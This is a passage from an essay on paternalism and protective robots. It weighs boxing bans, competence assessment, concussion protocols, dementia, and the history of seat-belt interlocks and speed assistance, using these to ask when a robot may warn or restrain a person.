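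The BMA could avoid the charge of inconsistency by accepting bans on equally dangerous sports, or by showing that no other sport is as dangerous. But if it singles out boxing because boxers try to hurt each other, it is no longer arguing only about how much harm they suffer. *On Boxing and Liberty*, a presidential address to a society of neurosurgeons, treats boxing as a question of liberty as well as medicine, and discusses where to draw the line between private life and public authority.

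The philosopher Nicholas Dixon defends a narrower restriction that would ban blows to the head but let boxers keep fighting. In later notes on his 2001 argument, Dixon describes two reasons for restricting the sport. One is "preemptive paternalism", which limits what boxers may do now to protect their ability to run their own lives later. The other is that poverty may leave some boxers so few alternatives that they are in effect coerced into boxing.

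The second reason is a form of soft paternalism, because it questions whether the choice is voluntary. It doesn't apply to a well-paid lawyer who boxes at weekends. Preemptive paternalism does apply to her, but Feinberg would reject it if she understands the risk, since he thinks her future is hers to risk. Someone who accepts only a weaker right would ask how much the rule takes from her, which is very little if she boxes for footwork and fitness, but most of what she wants from boxing if her aim is to win by knockout.

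Dixon's rule also depends on the medical facts. *Ethics, brain injuries and sports* examines his proposal alongside calls by Angelo Corlett and Pam Sailors to prohibit American football, and notes that Dixon and Sailors both rely on an empirical assumption linking the sport to brain injury. A robot referee could follow Dixon's rule by stopping punches to the head and allowing the rest. But if the lawyer understood the danger and wanted to take those punches, stopping them would still be hard paternalism. It would be much easier to justify than locking the gym, because the harm is more serious and the rule leaves much of the sport intact.

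Norway prohibited professional boxing by an act of 12 June 1981, which took effect on 1 January 1982. *After 33-Year Ban, Norway Legalizes Professional Boxing*, on the trade site Sherdog, gives the reason as medical precaution and reports that offenders faced up to three months in jail. In April 2014 *Høringsbrev*, a consultation letter from the Ministry of Culture (Kulturdepartementet), proposed repealing the act and changing the safety regulations for sports that allow knockouts.

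The national sports federation objected that health was one of its fundamental values and that commerce and entertainment had to give way to ethics and health, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Boxing ban about to fall*. The appeal to health is paternalistic, at least toward willing boxers. The complaint about commerce and entertainment is not clearly about the boxers' welfare, and it may help explain why the act singled out professionals.

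Norway's parliament voted 54 to 48 for repeal on 16 December 2014, as Tonight's *Norway ends ban on pro-boxing* (2014) reports. The best-known beneficiary was Cecilia Brækhus, a Norwegian world champion. NewsinEnglish.no's *Norway lifts its ban on boxing* explains that she could now defend her titles at home instead of in countries such as Denmark. Because she had been able to box abroad, the ban had restricted her without protecting her. It may have kept other Norwegians from turning professional, since The Sweet Science's *Pro Boxing Returns to Norway; It's Legal Again Thanks to Lady Cecilia* reports that there were only eight Norwegian professionals. Repeal came with conditions, including drug testing, that discouraged promoters at first. Norway's move from prohibition to regulation is closer to Dixon's approach than to the BMA's, although boxers may still hit each other in the head.

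### Costs to other people

Andre and Velasquez report the argument that restricting risky choices might always be justified, because an injury brings grief and expense to others and so nobody's choices affect only herself. Interference on these grounds would not be paternalistic, but the argument matters for premise 5. Anna can release the robot only from its duty to protect her, and she can't consent on behalf of her children or a rescuer.

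If any setback to others were enough, though, the argument would justify far too much. It would justify stopping Anna from emigrating because her parents may grieve, or from spending her life on the sofa because her neighbors help to pay for her medical care. Feinberg distinguishes setting back people's interests from wronging them. Anna's parents have no right that she stay, so she doesn't wrong them by leaving. Her young children do have a right to her care, so a climb that is likely to leave them without a parent may wrong them, and life insurance would replace only her income. The same reasoning applies to dangerous jobs, so a designer who accepts it can't restrict it to sport.

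Public medical costs are easier to deal with. Suppose a rugby match produces three injuries, about the professional average, and each costs the public $1,000 to treat. Charging each of the thirty players $100 would cover the bill. Someone who objected to the match only because of the cost should then be willing to let it go ahead.

Arneson uses a similar test against Feinberg. Many people approve of laws that make walkers wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg defends these laws on non-paternalistic grounds: without them, some walkers would wear dull clothes without considering the danger, the public would have to pay for some of the wounded, and hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson imagines that every walker knows the danger, that those who refuse to wear red must buy insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt. He still finds the law sensible,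 and infers that the walkers' own safety was reason enough for it. Someone who would drop the law under these conditions supported it to protect other people. The inference is weaker for Anna's rugby, because wearing red is almost no burden to a walker.

Rescuers face physical danger as well as expense. A self-regarding act is one whose risks fall only on the person who does it or on others who have agreed to bear them. Volunteers in a mountain rescue team have agreed to help climbers in trouble, so an ordinary climb can still be self-regarding. But they may not have agreed to search a ridge in a storm for someone who ignored their warning to stay off it. If they haven't, the robot has a reason to stop Anna that her consent can't remove, unless it can search the ridge itself in place of the volunteers.

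## When a risky choice is voluntary

The case for letting Anna climb assumed that she was sober, well informed and under no pressure. A robot at a real cliff will also meet people who are drunk, confused or mistaken about the route, and it needs a way to tell them apart from her.

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. He says that anyone who sees the man and has no time to warn him may seize him and turn him back. Mill argues that this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because being free means being able to do what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". This justification no longer applies once the man understands that the bridge is unsafe. If he still wants to cross, perhaps to reach a sick child on the other side, holding him back for his own good is hard paternalism.

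Mill has in mind a bridge that is certain to fail. When harm is possible but not certain, he thinks only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Others should warn him but not restrain him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Almost all sport involves this uncertain kind of danger, since even a reckless climb usually ends safely. Soft paternalism allows slightly more interference than Mill does, because it lets a protector hold someone briefly to find out whether he knows about the danger.

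### A standard that rises with the risk

Few choices are voluntary in every respect. According to Arneson, Feinberg treats a choice as less voluntary if the person makes it under duress, in a state unsuited to clear thinking, through bad reasoning, without careful thought, or because of a mistake about a relevant fact. For example, a diner who mistakes a shaker of white poison for salt has not voluntarily chosen to eat poison.

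A protector therefore has to decide how voluntary a choice must be for the protector not to interfere. Feinberg argues that the greater and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. If Anna has drunk two glasses of wine, for example, her choice to play table tennis is voluntary enough, but her choice to climb without a rope may not be.

The obvious objection is that this permits hard paternalism under another name. The wine affects Anna's judgment equally in both cases, and only the danger to her differs. Concern for her welfare, rather than any defect in her choice, therefore seems to explain why the two cases are treated differently.

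Medical ethics has a similar dispute over whether a patient needs more competence to refuse a life-saving treatment than to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. Her ability is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert add that one point of finding a patient competent is to let him make whatever decision he wants. A robot that could raise the standard whenever it calculated a high risk could declare every unroped climber incompetent without ever admitting that it had overruled a competent person.

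Defenders of the sliding standard reply that any threshold for competence is a compromise between freedom and protection. If freedom were all that mattered, doctors would honor any choice a patient could express. Defenders think the threshold should differ for refusing and accepting treatment, since a mistaken refusal may kill the patient and a mistaken acceptance usually won't. In replying this way, they concede that the patient's welfare helps to set the threshold.

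The standard is easier to defend if it governs how sure the robot must be that Anna can decide, rather than how good at deciding she must be. The robot can take her competence for granted before table tennis and check it more carefully before an unroped climb. Once she passes the check, the danger is no further reason to stop her. The check must not be so strict that most sober, experienced climbers would fail it, since it would then amount to a ban on climbing. Theorists of competence widely accept that most ordinary adults must count as competent most of the time.

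Arneson also criticizes Feinberg from the opposite direction. A man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road may be acting in character, and he may endorse being that kind of person even if he crashes. Feinberg says that nonvoluntary choices are foreign to the person who makes them, but this one seems to be the driver's own. Arneson therefore doubts that the line between voluntary and nonvoluntary choices can matter as much as Feinberg needs it to, though he isn't defending the race, which would endanger other people. At the least, haste alone is weak evidence against a choice. For example, it hardly matters that a swimmer dives from a high rock without stopping to think if he would still dive after a minute's thought.

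### The parts of a voluntary choice

Clinicians who assess whether patients can make their own decisions usually look for four abilities. Applied to climbing, they are:

| Ability | What it requires | A climber who lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Grasping the basic facts | Can't take in that a storm is coming |
| Appreciation | Believing that the facts apply to oneself | Can repeat the forecast but is sure that the storm can't touch him |
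| Reasoning | Weighing the options and their consequences | Can't connect the storm with the choice of route |
| Expressing a choice | Communicating a decision | Is too cold to indicate whether he wants to go on |

People can have some of these abilities without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat their view that she might die without the operation, but she talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She seems to have understood the facts without appreciating them. A robot that asks Anna only to repeat its warning would miss a failure to appreciate the risk.

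The Mental Capacity Act (2005), which applies in England and Wales, has a similar list but adds that the person must be able to retain the information. Scholars disagree about whether the two lists amount to the same test.

A voluntary choice also requires information and freedom from pressure, neither of which is an ability. An excellent climber may not have heard that yesterday's rain loosened the rock. She is competent, but like the man at the bridge, she doesn't know what she is choosing.

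Clinicians judge whether a patient is competent to make each decision, and their answer is yes or no because someone has to have the final say. They assess how she reaches the decision, not what she decides, and a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself show that she is incompetent. A robot applying the same standard would not treat a person's wish to climb without a rope as evidence in itself of incompetence.

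The four abilities may not be enough. In one small study, ten young women with anorexia scored about as well as healthy people on a standard competence test, yet told interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends or even life. Critics also worry that depressed patients pass the test but care less about risks than they would if they were well. A robot using the test could approve a climber who is taking risks because he is depressed. But a test that also judged emotions might wrongly fail autistic people, who can be able to decide even when their emotional responses differ from the norm. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify people like the depressed climber without also failing many who are merely unusual.

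### Children and athletes under pressure

Suppose Leo, who is eight, wants to skateboard down a steep road. He understands that falling hurts, but he probably doesn't appreciate that a head injury could affect him for the rest of his life. Because competence depends on the decision, he may still be competent to choose between two low ramps in a park.

If Leo isn't competent to decide about the road, the decision normally passes to his parents rather than to the robot, though his wishes still count. If they let him use the ramps with a helmet, the robot has no better claim than they do to choose how he spends the afternoon. If nobody is watching and he heads for the road, the robot should stop him, as Mill's exception for children allows.

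A professional footballer with an injured ankle may have all four abilities and know what the doctor thinks. If her coach threatens to end her contract unless she plays, her choice may still not be voluntary, because she makes it under duress. If she plays because she has wanted to be in a final since childhood, the pressure comes from her own values and is no reason to stop her. In both cases she may tell the robot that she wants to play, so it should ask her when the coach can't hear.

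It is often better to remove the pressure on a player to take a risk than to remove the player. A football team that has used all its substitutes is a player short if someone goes off injured, which gives an injured player a strong reason to stay on. Deccan Herald's *FIFA's major revamp on its 'concussion care'* reports that for the 2026 World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, planned an extra substitution for suspected concussion. The footballer's ankle injury wouldn't qualify, but a similar rule for other injuries would make it easier for her to say no to playing on.

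### Concussion

A blow to the head can impair the judgment a player needs to decide whether to continue. In the 2014 World Cup final, the German midfielder Christoph Kramer played on after a collision and later asked the referee whether this was the final. He could run and talk, but he could not retain basic facts about the match. At the 2022 World Cup, according to the Deccan Herald, the Iranian goalkeeper Alireza Beiranvand chose to continue after ten minutes of treatment for a clash of heads, and left on a stretcher shortly afterwards.

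Rugby union doesn't let players decide whether to continue after a suspected concussion. World Rugby's *3 Team*, the part of the sport's laws that covers replacements, requires them to leave the field immediately and permanently. In matches approved in advance by World Rugby, a player who needs a head injury assessment goes off temporarily and can return if cleared within 12 minutes. World Rugby's medical regulations bar anyone diagnosed with concussion from playing or training again that day. FIFA advises teams to remove players with suspected concussion and not to let them return the same day. In Cyprus Mail's *Former MLS forward Twellman calls for concussion protocols ahead of World Cup* (2026), Twellman complains that teams don't all apply the protocol to the same standard.

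These rules don't rely on players to report their own symptoms, and the evidence suggests that this is the right approach. In *Unrecognized and Unreported Concussions Among Community Rugby Players*, Wittmer, Buckley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,037 adults who played or had played community rugby. Of these, 32.4 per cent had deliberately not reported a concussion at some point in their lives. An estimated 42.2 per cent had failed to recognize one, based on symptoms that exceeded the number of diagnosed concussions. The sample was mostly American and came from rugby forums on social media, where people with a history of concussion may have been more likely to respond.

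A British survey of community rugby league, *Non-reporting of Sport-related Concussion Symptoms*, covered a much shorter period and found a similar problem. Of the 484 adult players surveyed, 43 per cent said they had not reported concussion symptoms from the 2020 and 2021 seasons. Wittmer and colleagues put the figure for elite players at 17 to 20 per cent.

Hiding a concussion and failing to notice one are different problems for a protector. Some players in the American survey kept quiet because they didn't want to miss future games, and at least some of them may have known what they were risking. Others didn't think they were concussed. In *Athlete Perspectives on Concussion Recognition and Management in Gaelic Games*, one player describes crying, having a headache and being sick on the evening after an injury, but not connecting these symptoms with concussion for a couple of days. That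 player was in the same position as the man at the bridge. Players can also judge their condition well. Ray (2025) notes in *Is rugby winning the war on head injuries* that Garry Ringrose ruled himself out of a Test match between Australia and the British & Irish Lions after a head injury in training.

Removing a player until someone can assess her is soft paternalism, because nobody yet knows whether she can decide. The ban for the rest of the day goes further, because a player with a mild concussion might pass a competence test by the evening and still want to train. World Rugby can answer that she accepted the rule when she joined the sport, while her head was clear. A robot on the touchline could enforce the rule on the same basis, but her acceptance of it wouldn't entitle the robot to stop her from going for a run at home a week later.

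### Dementia

Ruth is eighty, has Alzheimer's disease and wants to walk to the park alone. Even some strong opponents of paternalism make an exception for old people who can no longer look after themselves. *Legal Paternalism* (1980) describes an elderly couple who refuse to leave home or pay their bills, and whose heat and light are eventually cut off. It says most libertarians would probably let a relative take over the couple's affairs.

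Ruth's diagnosis alone doesn't put her in that position. She may know the way to the park on a quiet morning but get lost in the evening or in an unfamiliar town. The robot should assess her at her best, in surroundings she knows. If she can explain where she is going, how she will get back and what she will do if she gets lost, she can decide to go. She may also fall, but she can accept that risk, as any other adult can.

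Even if Ruth can't explain these things, she may still care a great deal about the walk. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things, even though they are too confused to work out how to get them. She thinks others should, within reason, help them pursue what they value. A robot could protect Ruth from getting lost by keeping her indoors or by walking with her. If she wants company, or doesn't mind it, walking with her is clearly better. If she values being alone, the robot could follow at a distance, although it would then have to consider whether she would object to being followed.

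Suppose Ruth wrote ten years ago, before she was ill, that nobody should let her go out if she developed dementia. Doctors generally assume that an advance directive takes effect once a patient can no longer make her own decisions. Jaworska argues that as long as someone can still value things, her current values matter more than her old instructions. If walking is now the best part of Ruth's day, the directive is a poor reason to lock the door.

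### A climber who asked to be stopped

Anna knows she takes bad risks when she is tired and close to a summit. Before leaving home, she asks the robot to turn her back if she hasn't reached the top by two o'clock, whatever she says at the time. At two o'clock she is a hundred metres short of the summit and tells the robot she has changed her mind.

On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, a person's authority over her life includes the power to commit herself in advance, so an earlier voluntary choice can limit a later one. Later approval cannot limit an earlier choice in the same way. If Anna had made no request, the robot could not justify turning her back by predicting that she would thank it next week, because her future approval would not show whether today's choice was voluntary.

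Anna's request is strong evidence of what she wants because she foresaw the situation, including her own change of mind. Ruth's directive is weaker evidence because she could only guess what her life with dementia would be like, and her values have changed since. At two o'clock Anna is tired and near the top, but her values are the same as they were at breakfast.

But the robot might have learned something Anna didn't anticipate. Perhaps she set the deadline because the forecast predicted storms at four, and the storms have now moved away. Enforcing the deadline would then no longer serve its purpose. She might also have a good reason to continue that has nothing to do with being tired, such as another climber in trouble above her.

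A designer could deal with most of this by having the robot ask Anna, when she makes the request, what the deadline is for, what would make it unnecessary, and how she can cancel it. Anna might decide she can cancel it at any time until she leaves the car, and after that only if the forecast improves. If she never asked for a binding arrangement, the robot should treat her request as a reminder to give her at two o'clock, since people often ask friends to talk them out of things without meaning to give up the final say.

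### How often a detector stops the wrong person

All these cases assume that the robot knows who is competent. In practice it has to infer this from signs such as slurred speech or an unsteady walk, and it will make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a serious moral failure either to leave someone who can't decide unprotected or to take the decision away from someone who can.

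Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a cliff, and 20 of them are not competent to decide whether to climb. The robot's detector is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, so the robot stops 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. Of the 116 people it stops, 98 are competent, so about 84 per cent of its interventions are mistakes.

The detector seems accurate, but competent climbers outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful stops. For at least half of the robot's stops to be correct, it could wrongly stop no more than 18 of the 980 competent climbers, which means judging them correctly more than 98 per cent of the time.

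The robot can do much better by questioning the people it has flagged before it stops anyone. Suppose it asks them what could go wrong on the climb and what they would do about it, and that 95 per cent of competent people answer satisfactorily and 90 per cent of the others don't. The table compares this with stopping everyone the detector flags, and with questioning all 1,000 climbers without a detector. The numbers of people are rounded.

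| Method | Competent people stopped | Others stopped | Others let through | Share of stops that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector only | 98 | 18 | 2 | 84% |
| Question only | 49 | 18 | 2 | 73% |
| Detector, then question | 5 | 16 | 4 | 23% |

Questioning each person the detector flags reduces the number of competent people stopped from 98 to about 5. The other 93 lose a minute instead of a day's climbing. But about two more people who can't decide for themselves get through. Stopping everyone the detector flags would be better only if letting one such person climb were roughly fifty times as bad as wrongly stopping a competent one.

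It surely isn't on a short climb above soft ground, but it might be on an unroped climb where a slip means death. The robot could then ask more questions, or ask the same person again after a few minutes, before turning anyone away. This is also the most defensible use of Feinberg's sliding standard. Greater danger makes it worse to let someone climb whose choice isn't voluntary, so the robot should check more carefully, but Anna doesn't need to be any cleverer to climb the harder route.

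The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the robot's errors in interpreting the answer to its question. If the robot flags a competent climber because she speaks unclearly, it may misunderstand her answer for the same reason. Someone who doesn't speak the robot's language could fail both checks despite fully understanding the mountain's dangers. Asking would then help less, and the same people would be stopped repeatedly.

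Asking people also works badly when they have a reason to lie. The man at the bridge has no reason to pretend he knows about the danger, but a concussed player who wants to keep playing may well say she feels fine. *Context Matters*, a study of university athletes, notes that diagnosing concussion still depends heavily on players disclosing their symptoms. Rugby's head injury assessment therefore tests memory and balance as well as asking about symptoms.

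Rugby already combines a detector with a check. In February 2026, a sensor in the mouthguard of the Australian player Ben Donaldson triggered an alert during a warm-up. He missed the start of the match while medical staff assessed him, but he passed and came on later (Le Rugbynistère, *Commotion suspectée à l'échauffement avant le coup d'envoi*). A normal result doesn't rule out concussion, so the protocol includes further assessments. Football has less evidence to rely on. *Football-Specific On-Pitch Concussion Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets out a standard check for use during matches, but says the check's diagnostic accuracy needs further evaluation.

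Removing players on suspicion can be right even though stopping climbers on suspicion is wrong, because concussion is common among players who show signs of it after a blow to the head. If half of 1,000 such players were concussed, the same 90 per cent detector would remove 450 of them and 50 of the others, so only one removal in ten would be a mistake. The robot at the cliff would come closer to that figure if it looked only at people who had just hit their heads in a fall or were leaving a bar.

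## Warning, refusing to help and physically stopping someone

A robot that has a good reason to protect someone still has to decide how. The First Law doesn't settle this, because shouting a warning and locking a gate both comply with it if they prevent the injury. But only the warning leaves the person free to take the risk.

Suppose Joe, an adult on holiday, is walking towards a stretch of sea with a strong current, and a robot is watching the beach. The table lists seven ways the robot could interfere, roughly in order of how much choice each leaves him.

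| Means | What the robot does | What Joe can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | Tells him where the current is | Anything he could do before |
| Asking for confirmation | Asks whether he means to swim there | Swim there once he has answered |
| Nudging | Puts the sunshades at the safe end of the beach | Swim there after a short walk |
| Adding delay | Makes him wait ten minutes | Swim there ten minutes later |
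| Refusing help | Won't carry his surfboard to the water | Carry it himself |
| Telling others | Calls the lifeguard or his family | Swim there, unless they stop him |
| Physically stopping | Blocks his path or holds him | Nothing until it lets go |

The term "nudge" comes from the 2008 book *Nudge* by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge is a change in how people encounter their options that predictably affects what they choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Moving the sunshades is a nudge, but charging people to swim near the current isn't. A warning gives Joe a reason that he can consider and reject, whereas the sunshades may influence him without his noticing. A nudge can therefore show less respect for his judgment than a ten-minute wait, even when it leaves him more options.

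There are other reasons the order is only rough. Telling Joe's wife removes none of his options, but he might mind it much more than a short delay. A warning repeated every thirty seconds could wear him down until he gave in. And a robot's refusal to carry a surfboard barely affects Joe, but it would keep someone out of the water if they couldn't lift the board themselves.

### The mildest means that works

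Under the principle of the least restrictive effective means, a protector should choose the effective means that takes away the least freedom. The Mental Capacity Act applies a version of this principle to people who can't make a decision for themselves. Anyone who acts for them must first consider whether a less restrictive act would achieve the purpose as effectively.

The principle doesn't cover whether the purpose itself is legitimate. If the robot's purpose is to keep Joe out of the water, it will try stronger and stronger means until one works, and if he is determined to swim, it will end up using force. If its purpose is only to make sure that he knows about the current and is able to decide, as in soft paternalism, a short conversation may achieve it completely, even if he then goes for a swim.

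A robot with that purpose would first tell Joe the facts. Suppose the current runs out to sea at 1.5 metres a second and Joe can swim at 1 metre a second. If he swims straight for the beach, the current will still carry him 30 metres farther out every minute. If he didn't know this, he will probably walk to the safe end once he is told, and the robot has nothing more to do.

If he keeps going, the robot can ask whether he means to swim here and how he plans to get back. A good answer would be that he will let the current carry him until it weakens, then swim along the shore before turning in. If he says he will just swim harder, he hasn't understood the warning.

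The nudge would work best before this conversation, since the robot can set out the sunshades before anyone arrives. Delaying Joe makes sense if his answer was muddled and the robot needs time to find out more, or if friends are daring him and he might change his mind in ten minutes. If he is sober and has answered well, the robot can mention that the current will be weaker in an hour, but it has no good reason to make him wait.

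The robot could also decline to carry his surfboard. But it shouldn't refuse to lend him a float, because he can swim without one, and refusing would only make the swim more dangerous.

Calling the lifeguard is easier to justify than calling Joe's wife, who could do little except put pressure on him. The lifeguard can see Joe anyway, so the call reveals almost nothing private, and it gives her time to get ready. She may also have to risk her own life to rescue him, so the robot has a reason other than Joe's own good to tell her.

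The robot is justified in holding Joe back if he is too drunk or confused to decide, or if he is running towards the water and can't hear the warning. In the second case, the robot should stop him, tell him about the current and let him go. It would then use force, the strongest means, before the warning, but only for a few seconds. If Joe goes in knowing about the current and later can't get back, the robot should rescue him, since choosing to swim doesn't mean he wanted to drown.

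### The seat-belt interlock

American car makers once had to build cars that wouldn't start for people who weren't wearing seat belts. From January 1972, NHTSA required new cars without automatic protection, such as airbags, to have a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt, or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat. From August 1973, starting with 1974 models, the agency required an ignition interlock that let the engine start only if the people in the front had pulled out or fastened their belts after sitting down.

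Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) brings together the research on its effects. One study observed drivers at 138 sites in six American metropolitan areas:

| Cars | Drivers wearing a belt |
| --- | --- |
| 1972 models with no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models with light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 models with light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 models with interlock | 59% |

A second study, in 19 cities, found a larger difference, with 67 per cent wearing belts in 1974 models and about 28 per cent in 1973 models. The interlock therefore roughly doubled belt use, while the buzzer had almost no effect.

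However, 41 per cent of the drivers of interlock cars in the first study were not wearing a belt. They had presumably got around the device by disconnecting it, pulling the belt out without fastening it, or unfastening the belt once the engine was running. The gains shrank over time as more people disabled the system, which in some cars meant only unplugging a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. A later NHTSA survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, also found that many interlocks had been disconnected.

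An earlier study of rental cars had suggested this might happen. Belt use was 23 per cent without any device, about 50 per cent with a reminder and 56 per cent with an interlock. The difference between the reminders and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own cars. People rarely tamper with a rental car, which may be why the buzzer worked so much better there than in privately owned cars. The Transportation Research Board could find no other NHTSA test of the interlock from before the rule took effect.

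In October 1974, after many complaints, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also allowed drivers and dealers to remove the interlocks already installed. Poor engineering was part of the trouble. The Day explains that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted person and keep the car from starting, and that the bypass button meant for such faults sometimes failed too. Manufacturers had received only about six months' notice.

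Even a perfect interlock would have drawn some objections, because it would have stopped people from idling the engine or moving the car a few metres without a belt. According to Marist Poll, NHTSA attributed the opposition partly to low belt use, which was only 11 to 14 per cent among the public at the time. (The observed rates were higher because they came from newer cars.) The device therefore interfered with what most drivers did every day.

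The reminder that replaced it was too weak to make much difference. Researchers fitted 818 rental cars with various reminders and watched drivers leave Phoenix airport. Among drivers whose cars had an eight-second chime and light, 13.1 per cent wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those whose cars had no reminder.

Belt use rose substantially only when states made it compulsory. According to the Transportation Research Board, it went from 14 per cent in 1984, when New York passed the first such law, to 62 per cent in 1992. Persuasion had limited success in Britain too. *Paternalism in Historical Context* says that new cars had to have front belts from 1965, but only 30 per cent of drivers were using them by the early 1970s, even after intensive advertising. Not wearing one became an offence in 1983, after at least ten attempts to pass a law.

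A fine is more coercive than a buzzer but in one way less restrictive than an interlock, because a driver in an emergency can still drive unbelted and risk the penalty. Beginning with its 2000 models, Ford added a reminder that is harder to ignore. It starts about a minute into an unbelted drive, chimes for six seconds, pauses for thirty, and repeats this for up to five minutes. Congress relaxed its limits on reminders in 2012.

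To find the least restrictive effective means, a designer has to consider whether people will keep using a device, as the interlock's history shows. The Transportation Research Board warns that a device can be so intrusive that people disable it, buy a different car or get it banned, until it has no effect. Suppose a strict device makes everyone who leaves it connected wear a belt, but half of all drivers disconnect it and don't wear one. A gentler device that nobody disconnects would do better if it persuaded 60 per cent of drivers to wear a belt. A designer who tested the devices only while they were connected would wrongly choose the strict one.

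Seat belts are also a favorable case for compulsion, because they cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45 per cent and are very little trouble to wear. If Americans disabled a device that required so little of them, and then repealed the rule behind it, a robot that locked climbers out of the mountains would probably meet much stronger resistance.

### Speed assistance

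The European Union now requires a less strict kind of protection in new cars, called intelligent speed assistance, which identifies the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The requirement has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and, with some exceptions, to all new cars since 7 July 2024. *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes the forms it may take. The car can warn the driver with a sound or vibration, make the accelerator pedal harder to press, or regulate the speed itself. Drivers can override the last two by pressing the pedal firmly enough. They can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

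This last feature is a nudge. Drivers can still exceed the limit, but those who dislike the system have to turn it off on every trip, whereas they could permanently disable an interlock by pulling one plug.

The driver's override may seem too generous, because speeding endangers other people and the driver can't consent for them. Yet it was the American seat-belt device that stopped the car, even though an unbelted driver mostly endangers himself. Some of the risk does fall on others, because an unbelted passenger in the back can crush the person in front. A Japanese study found that this increased a belted front-seat occupant's risk of death nearly fivefold.

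The better argument for the override is that the systems make mistakes. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

| Car | Correct limit, share of distance | Correct limit when it changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
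| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three met the EU's standard for approval, which requires the correct limit to be displayed for 90 per cent of the distance. But a driver notices errors most when the limit changes. On a journey with twenty changes, the BMW would get about two wrong and the MG about five. According to FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, some cars also displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5 and 100 mph.

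A wrong warning is a nuisance, but a car that held its driver to 5 mph on a motorway could kill her. The more a machine restricts people, the more accurate it has to be. On these figures, the cars are accurate enough to warn drivers but not to override them.

Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance says that errors like these are why people turn the system off. That is plausible, but the tests measured only how accurate three cars were, not how many drivers turned the system off. The benefits are also uncertain. According to Rzeczpospolita, the European Transport Safety Council has cited estimates that widespread use, even with an override, could eventually reduce road deaths by 20 per cent. Those estimates will be too high if many drivers turn the system off at the start of each journey.

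A safety feature can be acceptable without an override. Since 2020, Volvo has limited its new cars to 180 km/h, and drivers can't override the limit by pressing the pedal harder. The company admitted that the decision was controversial and might lose it customers. But few drivers will notice, because hardly any European roads outside Germany allow such speeds. A fixed limit on something people rarely want to do may restrict them less than a constant warning about something they do every day.

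### Care robots and falls

Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, wrote the article in The Conversation about the care robot and the steep walk. He argues that a robot should respect a competent adult's decision as long as it leads only to minor injury. This means the robot should not stop her from acting, for example by blocking the door, or tell others, including her family, what she does. According to CORDIS's *Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics should be updated for the 21st century*, Sorell had worked on ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project to develop a robot companion for older people living at home.

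Sorell and Draper (2014) make the fuller argument in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, a paper from that project. They say such a robot should promote autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness, and that autonomy should normally prevail when these values conflict. We don't think a forgetful or injured forty-year-old has lost the right to make her own mistakes, and an older person is no less an adult. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use it. If a flood sensor goes off in her home, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next.

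Sorell and Draper say a robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony, even if she asks, because it normally couldn't tell whether she was competent to make the request. It should stop an activity if she falls or her vital signs suddenly change, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes. A fall that counts as minor at forty-five may be serious at ninety, but they want the threshold for overriding her to stay high, because very cautious safety rules could leave a frail person with no choices.

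Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, then examined whether the people such robots would affect agreed. The project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, some of informal carers such as relatives, and some of paid carers. They discussed four invented users of a robot called Care-O-bot, which can fetch things, give reminders and summon help:

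- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions that she walk around, which would help them heal.
- Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing and doesn't want the robot to introduce him to an online forum.
- Nina, 70, has a robot that won't help her until she says please and thank you.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law.

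Participants generally wanted people to settle these disputes by compromise, persuasion or negotiation, and doubted that a robot could do this as well as a person. They disagreed about what should happen if talking failed. Older people tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to concede, and one would have told Louis that they couldn't support him at home unless he accepted the alerts.

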